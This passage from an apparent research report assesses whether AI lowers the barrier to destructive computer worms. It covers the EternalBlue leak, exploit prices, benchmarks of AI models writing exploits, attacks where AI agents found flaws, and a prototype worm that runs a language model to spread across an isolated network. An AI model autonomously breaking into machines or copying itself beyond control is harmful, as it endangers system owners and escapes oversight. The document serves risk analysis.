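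All four conditions for an elite exploit matter for a worm. A worm that needs people to click on something spreads more slowly, and defenders can warn people what to avoid. Remote code execution lets the worm run on machines its author has never had access to. High privileges let it destroy more, sometimes including backups. The number of machines running the vulnerable software limits the number of possible victims.

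### The development and leak of EternalBlue

EternalBlue, the exploit that both 2017 worms used, came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Three former NSA operators said in a 2019 New York Times story, carried by the NZ Herald, that analysts took almost a year to find a flaw in Microsoft's software and develop the exploit. At first EternalBlue often crashed computers, which could have alerted the targets, but it became a reliable tool for gathering intelligence.

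The NSA kept the flaw secret for more than five years. Former employees told the New York Times that the agency never seriously considered alerting Microsoft. But Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) quotes a Washington Post report that some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should reveal it.

The Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. In 2016 they tried to auction their collection for $560 million and received bids of only about $1,000. Those bids are weak evidence of what EternalBlue was worth, because the group did not reveal that it had the exploit until it gave it away, and losing bidders could not get their money back.

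| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 at the latest | The NSA has EternalBlue |
| December 2016 | Russian hackers start work on NotPetya |
| February 2017 | Researchers find an early WannaCry that cannot spread; the NotPetya team may already have the stolen exploits |
| Early 2017 | The NSA warns Microsoft |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
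| 12 May 2017 | North Korea's WannaCry spreads |
| 27 June 2017 | Russia releases NotPetya |

WannaCry came four weeks after the Shadow Brokers leak, and NotPetya less than 11 weeks after it. Users had a month before the leak to install the patch, but according to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, NSA officials failed to tell the outside world how serious the flaw was.

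### Did the leak make the 2017 worms possible?

Halstead and Righetti call the leak an unusual natural experiment. In Johansmeyer's dataset, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009, and both appeared soon after the leak made elite exploits free. If the rest of the work of building a worm had been the main obstacle, free exploits should not have made so much difference.

Two worms are a small sample, and because both followed the same leak, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Russia had also started work on NotPetya four months before the leak, so it was evidently already planning some kind of attack. NotPetya could also infect machines that were patched against the leaked exploits, so it did not rely on them alone to spread.

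It is also unclear what the leak changed for the two states. They may have been unable to develop elite exploits, or they may have had some but been saving them for espionage. Using one of their own in a worm would have meant losing it, whereas a leaked exploit with a patch already available would soon lose its value anyway. Halstead and Righetti are unsure which explanation is right, but they think Russia probably could develop elite exploits and North Korea probably couldn't.

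Both explanations suggest that elite exploits were scarce even for states. An AI model that produced them cheaply would give weaker states a new ability and stronger states less reason to save the exploits they had.

The explanations apply much less to individuals and criminal groups. None of them used the free code for an attack on the scale of WannaCry, so the rest of the work was probably hard too, at least in the time available. Halstead and Righetti accept this, and say the remaining work could still be a meaningful obstacle for less skilled attackers if AI helped only with exploits.

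The later use of EternalBlue suggests that ability was not the only limit. The NZ Herald story describes a February 2018 attack on Allentown, Pennsylvania, that disrupted city services for weeks and cost about $1 million to fix. The city's chief information officer called the code "commodity malware", meaning criminals could buy it on the dark web. Experts familiar with the attack said the hackers had used EternalBlue.

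Within a year of the leak, criminals could use a state-built exploit with little understanding of it, because somebody had packaged it for them. They used it against one organisation at a time, which fits their financial motives. EternalRocks, the worm without a destructive payload, also suggests that some people could do much of the work of building a destructive worm but chose not to destroy anything. Its developer shut it down within weeks, after the media noticed it.

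### What exploits sell for

The high prices people pay for elite exploits are another reason to think they are hard to develop. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, explained that exploits needing no action by the victim command the highest prices because they are very difficult to achieve. Halstead and Righetti collected prices from three kinds of buyer and seller.

| Market | Price | What the money buys |
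|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | $100,000 to $1 million | A report to the company that makes the product, so that it can fix the flaw |
| Brokers | $1 million to $7 million | The exploit code, usually for resale to governments |
| Spyware companies | $100,000 to $800,000 per infected device | Use of a finished spying tool, but not the code |

Some offers are now higher. Schneier (2025), in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*, reported that Apple was offering $2 million for an exploit that needs no action by the victim. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* reports that the Russian broker Operation Zero offered $20 million for a full set of exploits against phones.

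But these are advertised prices, and few actual sales are public. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation that separates confirmed sales from offers, does not count Operation Zero's $20 million as a confirmed price. It estimates that brokers have historically paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum. At that rate, a broker offering $7 million would actually pay about $2 million to $5 million.

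Brokers and companies that offer bounties also pay for different things. A broker usually wants an exploit that nobody else has and that will stay secret, while a company offering a bounty wants to fix the flaw. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, from the same website as the compilation, warns against treating broker prices and bounties as prices for the same product.

Most of the highest prices are for exploits against phones, which are valuable for spying on people. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* reports that, as of early 2026, the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits of this kind and $5 million for Android ones. A high price could therefore reflect governments' desire to read people's messages as much as the difficulty of writing the exploit. Prices have also risen since 2019, when Crowdfense's top offer was $3 million. Halstead and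 Righetti think better security is one cause, but note that exploits may have become more profitable to use.

High prices for elite exploits suggest that very few individuals could develop one when the prices were set, although we can't infer from the prices how much work it takes. If just 1% of the 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals (TA2) could each develop one a year, there would be 100 to 1,000 new elite exploits every year, and brokers would have little reason to pay millions for each.

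A competition that Google's Project Zero security team ran in 2016 supports the same conclusion. Hackers had six months to take over Android phones knowing only the owners' phone numbers and email addresses. First prize was $200,000, and nobody submitted a viable entry. However, a broker might have paid far more, so anyone with such an exploit could have had good reason to sell it elsewhere.

### What one costs to develop

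Halstead and Righetti also estimated what EternalBlue cost to develop. They assumed a year of work by one, three or five people, each on a salary of $130,000 in 2012, and multiplied by 1.4 for the employer's other costs. The result was $182,000, $546,000 or $910,000, which is about $250,000 to $1.3 million in 2026 dollars.

Only the year of work comes from people who knew about the project, and the number of analysts is a guess. The estimate also leaves out the cost of any failed attempts to find a similar exploit. Matching EternalBlue would probably cost more today, because security has improved and an attacker would probably need to chain three or four exploits to do what it did alone. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of elite exploits in general at $100,000 to $1 million, although elsewhere they allow for up to $10 million.

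The table uses the same assumptions to test their main claim, that the exploit is harder than everything else combined. It compares a year of work by one to five people with their estimate for developing WannaCry once the exploit existed.

| Assumption | Exploit (EternalBlue) | Rest of the worm (WannaCry) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 person-months | 3 person-months |
| Middle | 36 person-months | 12 person-months |
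| High | 60 person-months | 25 person-months |

On the middle assumptions, the exploit took three times as much work as the rest of WannaCry. But if one analyst developed EternalBlue and five people spent five months on the rest, the exploit took only half as much work. The timelines therefore support the claim only weakly, as Halstead and Righetti admit. Person-months also don't measure how rare the skills are. A team short of programmers can hire more, but it may not find anyone who can discover a serious flaw in Windows.

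The cost estimate is less useful for ruling out individuals. Halstead and Righetti reason that TA2 attackers have at most $10,000 for one operation, far less than an elite exploit costs. But nearly all of that cost is wages, which people working for themselves don't have to pay. A skilled person with a year to spare could put in 12 person-months while spending very little. The market evidence is a better reason to think few individuals would succeed.

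### Elite exploits found in use since 2020

Google's Project Zero keeps a public list of zero-day exploits that researchers have caught attackers using. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to review the 287 recent entries, and it classified nine (about 3%) as plausibly elite. Attackers used four of them between 2020 and 2024 and five in 2025. Nobody has independently checked the results.

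Seven of the nine exploits target phones or messaging apps, and spyware companies developed most of those seven. The other two target Microsoft's Exchange and SharePoint, which many organisations run on their own servers. These two may not belong on the list. Halstead and Righetti say that the exploit behind the Code Red worm of 2001 reached too few servers to be elite, only a few hundred thousand, but they give no count for Exchange or SharePoint.

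They conclude that no TA1 or TA2 attacker developed any of the nine. That is probably right about attackers, but the Exchange case shows that the ability isn't confined to states and large companies. A security researcher known as Orange Tsai, who looks for flaws so that companies can fix them, led the team that discovered the Exchange flaws. He has won many hacking competitions, so he isn't a typical professional, and the rule that everyone at one level is equally capable doesn't account for people like him.

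The list leaves out exploits that nobody has detected. Spies try to avoid detection, as the NSA did with EternalBlue for years, so the true number is certainly higher. But destructive attacks are much harder to miss, so if individuals had been using elite zero-day exploits to wipe data on many machines, somebody would probably have noticed. The rise in 2025 may mean that attackers developed more exploits or that defenders got better at finding them.

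In 2021 a Chinese state-sponsored group used the Exchange exploit against tens of thousands of organisations. Microsoft judged that the exploit could in effect have powered a worm, but unlike in 2017, no major destructive worm followed. An elite exploit against widely used software is therefore not enough, even when a capable state has one, because someone also has to want to use it destructively.

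### Could a worm do without one?

Elite exploits may be very hard to develop, but that matters less if attackers don't need them. Expert reviewers told Halstead and Righetti that worms might do comparable harm without such exploits. Halstead and Righetti accept that this is possible and leave the question to future research.

It used to be possible to build a destructive worm without an elite exploit. Of the four worms in Johansmeyer's dataset that destroyed data, two (ILOVEYOU and SirCam) did not use one. Both relied on people opening email attachments, which works much less well now. Still, the 2017 leak shows only that elite exploits made two worms possible, not that a destructive worm requires one.

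Some security professionals also think that powerful exploits get too much attention. TrustedSec's *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's Mythos model is very good at finding bugs and useful for developing exploits, but argues that people focus on dramatic technical feats and neglect what matters in practice. That argument is about the risks most organisations face, and a single powerful exploit could matter much more in a rare, very large attack.

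### Who can develop one today?

In the second wave of their survey, Halstead and Righetti asked how likely an attacker at each level would be to develop an elite exploit with 12 months of effort and no further improvement in AI. The table gives the medians and the range that Halstead and Righetti thought plausible.

| Level | Authors | Authors' range | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
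| TA1, hobbyist | 0% | about 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TA2, individual professional | 0.1% | about 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| TA3, experienced group | 6% | 1–10% | 1% | 25% |
| TA4, lesser cyber state | 33% | 5–60% | 27% | 70% |
| TA5, leading cyber state | 95% | 90–100% | 94% | 95% |

There is little disagreement about either end of the scale. The United States and its allies have developed several elite exploits, and Halstead and Righetti assume that China is comparably capable. The middle is much less certain. North Korea has used zero-day exploits, but Halstead and Righetti know of no case where one was elite. Some experts gave states at its level a 1–5% chance, while others gave them more than 50%. For TA3 and TA4, Halstead and Righetti adjusted their own figures towards the survey, so those figures are not an independent check on it.

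Halstead and Righetti take the answers as broad agreement that exploits are much harder than the rest of a worm. Their own estimates for individuals fit that reading. They estimated that 0.1% of TA2 attackers' attempts at an exploit would succeed, compared with 8% for the remaining work. The superforecasters' medians, 0.5% and 7%, imply a smaller gap. For TA3 groups, the superforecasters gave 25% and 50%, which makes the exploit only half as likely to succeed as the rest.

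The experts' medians for TA2 are 0% for both tasks, which is a different view of the problem. If an individual can't do either part, an exploit from an AI model leaves them still unable to build a worm. By Halstead and Righetti's figures, the same exploit would raise that person's chance of building one from about one in 12,500 to about one in 12, assuming that the two abilities are unrelated. (In practice they probably go together, so the chance without AI would be somewhat higher.)

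The respondents had also read a 16-page version of the study before answering. It left out Halstead and Righetti's estimates, but its background on destructive worms may have influenced the respondents' answers. Any agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

The estimates for individuals are also the most likely to be out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was already measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, describes a test in which AI models looked for a critical flaw in browser software. Eight months earlier, the best model had failed to find the flaw at a cost of $350, whereas a newer one found it in 13 minutes for about $4. Finding a flaw is only the first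 part of developing an elite exploit, but it is part of what took the NSA's analysts almost a year.

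## How good is AI at finding and exploiting unknown flaws?

AI models now find serious unknown flaws in widely used software, and since April 2026 the best models have also been able to turn many flaws into working exploits. This makes the argument about zero-days much stronger than it was when Halstead and Righetti ran their survey. However, none of the exploits described below clearly meets all four conditions for an elite exploit. The most impressive exploits came from experts with large computing budgets, so they are weak evidence of what an individual professional (TA2) could do.

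### Finding a flaw is only the first task

Anyone who wants to use an unknown flaw has to find it, show that it is real and serious, and write an exploit for it. Many flaws fail the second step because an attacker can only use them to crash a program.

In most older tests, an AI model passed if it wrote a "proof of concept", meaning code that triggers the flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that triggering a flaw does not show that an attacker could use it to do harm.

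A worm's exploit has to work on many different machines, often at the first attempt, with nobody on hand to fix problems.

Low success rates in tests are less reassuring than they look, because a model that fails in nine out of ten attempts to write an exploit can still produce one that works almost every time it is used.

### The record before Mythos

Halstead and Righetti begin their history in 2024, when Google's Project Zero team reported that an AI agent had found an exploitable flaw in widely used software. The team believed this was the first public case of its kind, but thought an existing automated tool would probably have done at least as well. In June 2025 an AI system from the security company XBOW topped the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a website where people report flaws for rewards, and by August it led the world ranking.

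By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, it found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser, 14 of them high-severity. Those 14 equal about a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla had fixed in Firefox over the previous year.

The same model was poor at writing exploits. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have it exploit the Firefox flaws. Only two worked, and only on a test version that lacked some of the browser's normal protections. At that point, an attacker with a leading AI model could have found plenty of flaws but would still have needed an expert to exploit most of them.

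### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from specific training, so other companies' models will probably gain it too.

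The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had been testing only weeks earlier.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found | 181 working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws, with two hours for each and some protections turned off | 157 successes | 15 successes |
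| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with protections on | Full success on 21 | None |
| Simulated company network | Complete a 32-step attack | 22 steps on average; finished in 3 of 10 attempts | 16 steps on average; never finished |

In the Firefox, ExploitGym and ExploitBench tests, the model received a flaw that somebody had already found, so these results measure only its ability to write exploits. University researchers led the work on ExploitGym and ExploitBench. Anthropic ran its own models on both, and the ExploitBench researchers checked the results.

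Mythos Preview exploited only 17% of the flaws in ExploitGym. But ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of takeover the test required, which would mean Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the flaws it could have. It also took over the target in another 69 cases by using a different flaw from the one it was given.

On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for one flaw that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time. One of the benchmark's creators had privately considered the same approach and dismissed it as too complex, according to Cheng and colleagues. This is a single case in a test environment, so it does not show that the exploit would work on millions of machines with different settings.

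Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on up-to-date software without telling it about any flaws. It ran the model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The model gained full control of the program in ten cases, or about one in 700, while Opus 4.6 never did. Although that success rate is low, an attacker could run a search like this automatically and ignore the failures.

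### How much help and money did it need?

The model found almost all of these flaws with no human help beyond a short instruction from Carlini and colleagues to look for one. They also describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

That anecdote is some of the most relevant evidence about less skilled users, but it isn't a controlled test. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried and failed. The engineers also worked at an AI company, where they could use a system that experts had set up.

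The costs were modest for a company but high for an individual. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed, so the total is a better measure of what it cost to find.

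Many of the flaws would also be of limited use to a worm's author. The 27-year-old flaw was the most serious one Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, and it let an attacker crash machines remotely but not take them over. The model found another promising flaw in software that runs virtual machines, but failed to write a working exploit for it.

Anthropic says the model found thousands of high-severity and critical flaws, but that total depends largely on the model's own ratings. Experts hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. But as of April, Anthropic had published details of very few of the flaws, because fewer than 1% had patches.

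### An independent test

The simulated network in the table belongs to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

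A 30% success rate would be enough for many attackers, because five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

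The model failed on a second AISI network, which imitates industrial equipment, but a later version finished it in three of ten attempts. AISI also found that models kept making progress as it allowed them more computation, up to the largest amount it tried. A test with a fixed computation limit may therefore understate what a patient attacker with more money could get from the same model.

### Was it really a big jump?

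Two months after Mythos Preview came out, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group found a clear jump in writing exploits but was much less sure about a jump in finding flaws.

On exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). At the earlier pace, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Because the two intervals overlap, it is less certain that Mythos Preview is ahead of GPT-5.5 than that either model is ahead of the trend.

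Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Epoch AI thinks the sceptics were partly right, because some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Several older benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the models.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of newly published serious flaws at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. This could mean that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, or that organisations had suddenly spent far more on looking for them. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Epoch AI could not separate the two effects.

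Two other pieces of evidence suggest that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The security startup AISLE says that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. However, recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools he already used.

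The curl result may be due more to curl than to the model, since there may have been few flaws left to find. It does suggest that repeated checking can use up the flaws that AI is able to find. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Both leave people with less to check.

Other commentators disagree about how to describe the jump. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos was not a break in the trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, though he thinks the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put himself at "50/50" on that question. The risk from worms depends more on how capable the models now are than on whether the jump should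 have surprised anyone.

Later models have improved further. Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June 2026, completed 37% of the attack scenarios in a benchmark by the company Irregular, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview and 17% for Opus 4.8. Google's older Gemini 3 Pro completed none.

### A Chrome exploit in six days

By August 2026, an expert could get comparable results from a model that anyone could use. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes how XBOW combined three unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser into an exploit that could run code on a Windows computer. One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built it in six days with AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google confirmed and fixed the flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its top reward for a Chrome exploit.

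Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before AI this would have taken a team of four about six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. The six days are a little misleading, though, because by August XBOW had experience and tools that a newcomer would lack. It had set itself the challenge in January, and its first exploit of this kind took two months.

The agents searched the browser's code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploit. The researchers chose the targets, questioned the agents' results and decided which pieces to combine. Google already knew about one of the flaws, so the researchers replaced it with a spare. Expert judgement still seems to have mattered, but we can't tell from this work how badly someone without it would have done.

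XBOW estimates that the six days of work cost about $40,000 in AI charges. That is four times the most that a TA2 attacker, as Halstead and Righetti define it, can spend on an operation. The $20,000 search of OpenBSD would also exceed the limit. Costs like these would rule out many individuals today, but probably not for long, because the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling fast.

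### Attacks in which AI found the flaw

In the best-documented case, attackers used AI agents to break into two universities in East Asia. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found the attackers' server open to the public in September 2026, where it could read their instructions to the agents and see what the agents had done.

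The attackers gave Cairn, a free tool that coordinates AI agents, the addresses of some computers and told it to get access. The agents found an unknown flaw in an application for medical images in 11 minutes, according to Amazon, and used it. The attackers then used the same flaw against the second university. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since listed the flaw.

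The agents also failed often. One unsuccessful attempt took 148 actions over 16 hours. In another, they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. Amazon has "high confidence" that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no earlier mention of the flaw. But the flaw was in specialist software, where finding one is probably much easier than in Windows.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had reported an earlier case in May, the first in which Google had seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit in a wide-scale attack, which Google may have prevented.

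That exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a web-based administration tool, which is much more limited than taking over any computer that runs the software. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* adds that Google thought it unlikely that the attacker had used Mythos. If Google was right, attackers could already use less capable or more widely available models to develop some zero-day exploits by the spring.

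In a third case, it is less clear whether AI found the flaws. An AI agent used two zero-days to break into the systems of DIVD, a Dutch organisation that helps people report flaws, and gained full control within seconds (Paganini, 2026, *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*). The speed of the attack is not evidence that AI discovered the flaws, because an agent can use a zero-day that a person found.

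### Known flaws may matter more at first

So far, attackers seem to have gained more from AI's help with known flaws than from zero-days. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports Google's figures for January 2025 to August 2026:

| | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers used | 127 | 141 |
| The same, per month | about 11 | about 18 |
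| Zero-days that attackers used, per month | 8 | 11 |

Zero-days therefore account for about three of the seven extra flaws a month. Google's researchers suggest that most of the increase comes from known flaws, and that attackers may be using AI to study patches and public announcements. This explanation is plausible, but the counts alone cannot confirm it.

Attackers used about one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026. The number published each month rose from about 5,000 in January to nearly 11,000 in August, so published flaws are increasing much faster than attackers' use of them. Because attackers use so few flaws, the number AI finds is a poor measure of danger.

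However, the flaws that AI finds tend to be more serious. Half of those that Google thinks AI discovered allow remote code execution, one of the four conditions for an elite exploit, compared with 26% of the rest. Google's researchers think this is largely because people use AI tools to check the most sensitive software, as research programmes ask them to.

AI has also shortened the time between a patch and an exploit. In one test, Mythos Preview wrote proof-of-concept exploits for 18 of 21 recently patched flaws in the core of Windows, and the first came 31 minutes after the patch was released. Those exploits were not necessarily ready to use in an attack. But in November 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google had found attackers using an AI system that exploited patched flaws with no human involvement.

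A worm does not need a zero-day to reach unprotected machines, as both of the 2017 worms showed. If AI lets an attacker write an exploit within hours of a patch's release, most users will not have installed the patch yet, and the attacker can skip the harder job of finding an unknown flaw. Halstead and Righetti's definition of an elite exploit does not require a zero-day, so an exploit for a patched flaw can qualify.

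### Has any model reached Elite Exploit Uplift?

Elite Exploit Uplift is the hypothetical result in which 25% of TA2 attackers succeed. Whether AI has reached it depends partly on what the exploits can do. The table compares four results with the conditions for an elite exploit.

| Exploit | No action by the victim | Runs code remotely | High privileges | Over 10 million systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
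| Mythos Preview, FreeBSD operating system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview, eight exploits for Windows | Attacker needs access first | No | Yes | Probably |
| XBOW and GPT-5.6 Sol, Chrome on Windows | No, the victim must open a web page | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Attackers using Cairn, medical imaging software | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Almost certainly not |

The FreeBSD exploit comes closest, because it falls short only on the number of systems it affects. That could still be a big gap, since software that runs on more than 10 million machines usually gets more attention from its makers and from researchers, which likely makes an equally powerful flaw harder to find. But the Chrome and Windows results show that AI can help write serious exploits for very popular software. It would not be surprising if a model had already written an elite exploit that nobody has made public.

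Halstead and Righetti do not think the bar has been met, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as good as Mythos would meet it.

This reasoning is mistaken because the imagined study would measure what people can do with access to a model, not whether the public has that access. A model could pass the test inside a company months before any attacker could use it. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos to become widely available within six to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027.

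The survey's respondents expected a much longer wait. The median expert thought AI would reach Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031, and the median superforecaster thought 2029. Elsewhere, Halstead and Righetti give 2032 and 2030 for the survey's first wave, so respondents may have moved their forecasts slightly earlier between waves. All the forecasts came before Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now say the dates look conservative.

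That seems right, but a jump of seven months is not enough to move a forecast from 2031 to 2026. For a shift that large, the respondents must also have expected the earlier trend to slow down, or thought that the imagined study demands far more than the benchmarks do. The latter may still be true, because a benchmark gives the model a flaw or a target and checks the answer automatically, while the study requires ordinary professionals to choose a target, find the right flaw and know when they have succeeded.

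### The missing test

Halstead and Righetti cite Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) on the limits of tests of hacking ability. A model with a weak score may still be dangerous, because people may get more out of it than the test did. The tests also leave out who would use the model and what else they would need, so a strong score does not show that the model is too dangerous. The results above have both problems, and better benchmarks would only partly solve them.

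The most useful missing evidence is a trial in which people at the TA2 level have three months with a leading model without safeguards to write an exploit for up-to-date, widely used software. The trial would also need to record what they spent and test whether the exploits worked on many differently configured machines. RAND's 2025 trial was much shorter and used much weaker models.

Such a trial would be expensive but feasible. With 40 people, it would take ten person-years of work, plus $1.6 million if each person spent as much on AI as XBOW did. Even then, if ten of the 40 succeeded, matching the 25% in the definition, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. A comparison group without AI would probably have no successes, given Halstead and Righetti's estimate of 0.1% for unaided TA2 attackers.

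A result below 25% would not necessarily be reassuring, because the danger could grow a great deal before AI reaches that level. With 10,000 to 100,000 attackers at this level of skill, a 5% success rate would mean 500 to 5,000 people who could write an elite exploit, compared with ten to 100 at the unaided rate. The 25% threshold is still useful for making a survey question clear.

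## Would a worm driven by its own AI model need unknown flaws?

A worm written with AI's help is still ordinary software. Once released, it can do only what its code allows, and it usually relies on one or a few exploits. An AI-driven worm would run an AI model as it spread and use it to work out how to get into each machine it came across.

A conventional worm needs a flaw that a great many machines share, which is why a zero-day exploit is so valuable to the worm's author. An AI-driven worm could enter one machine through an old, unpatched flaw and the next through a default password. None of the flaws it used would have to be unknown or widespread, and patching any one of them would not stop it.

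Until recently such worms were mostly a theoretical worry, and Halstead and Righetti leave them out of their estimates. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the skills they would need to copy themselves without human control. The models posed no credible threat of doing so, but they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. Three groups published more worrying results in 2026.

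### The Toronto experiment

In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto reported building a working prototype of such a worm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and smart devices. The team had planted at least one weakness on every machine, none of them a zero-day. Some were documented flaws, including the one that both of the 2017 worms used, and others were mistakes such as default passwords.

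The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single powerful data-centre graphics processor. The researchers did not retrain the model. They started the worm on one machine, left it alone for a week, and repeated this 15 times.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and ran copies of itself on 20.4 (62% of the network). Guan and colleagues say that it broke into 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Their figure seems to be 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses identified.

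The worm got full control in 44% of individual attempts. Most failures came from errors in the attack code it wrote, not from choosing the wrong approach. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the success rate for a complete attack at about 37%, which Clark considers high enough to be concerning but still poor. The worm did better than that over a week because its copies kept retrying machines where earlier attempts had failed.

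The researchers also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues conclude that it could turn newly published information into working exploits before most organisations had installed a patch. But for two of the three flaws, the published information included instructions for exploiting them, and following instructions is easier than writing an exploit from an announcement alone. The worm also succeeded less often, in 13 of 27 attempts, against the one flaw that allowed remote code execution.

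### What this means for zero-days

So an AI-driven worm would not need unknown flaws (zero-days), at least on a network like this one. Guan and colleagues point out in their FAQ about the work that most real attacks don't use them either.

The contrast with older worms is less sharp than the paper suggests. WannaCry and NotPetya also spread through a flaw that already had a patch. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that new infections cost the attacker almost nothing with earlier worms too, though they stress that the cost is now zero. The novelty is the number of different weaknesses that a single worm can use.

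How much danger this adds depends on how many real machines have a weakness that the model can find and use. The experiment doesn't show this, because every machine in it had one. If only one machine in ten did, a conventional worm could still spread, because it can try many machines very quickly. The Toronto worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each target, so it would have spent most of its time on machines it could not enter.

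The AI-driven worm was slow even when every machine was vulnerable, taking about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, whereas WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers within a day. Guan and colleagues expect AI-driven worms to get faster as hardware and models improve. For now, an attacker who wanted to hit millions of machines before anyone could respond would still do better with an elite exploit.

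The experiment also began inside the network, where every machine could contact every other. It is therefore better evidence of how far a worm might get within one badly protected organisation than of how it would move between organisations, the kind of spread that made the 2017 attacks so costly.

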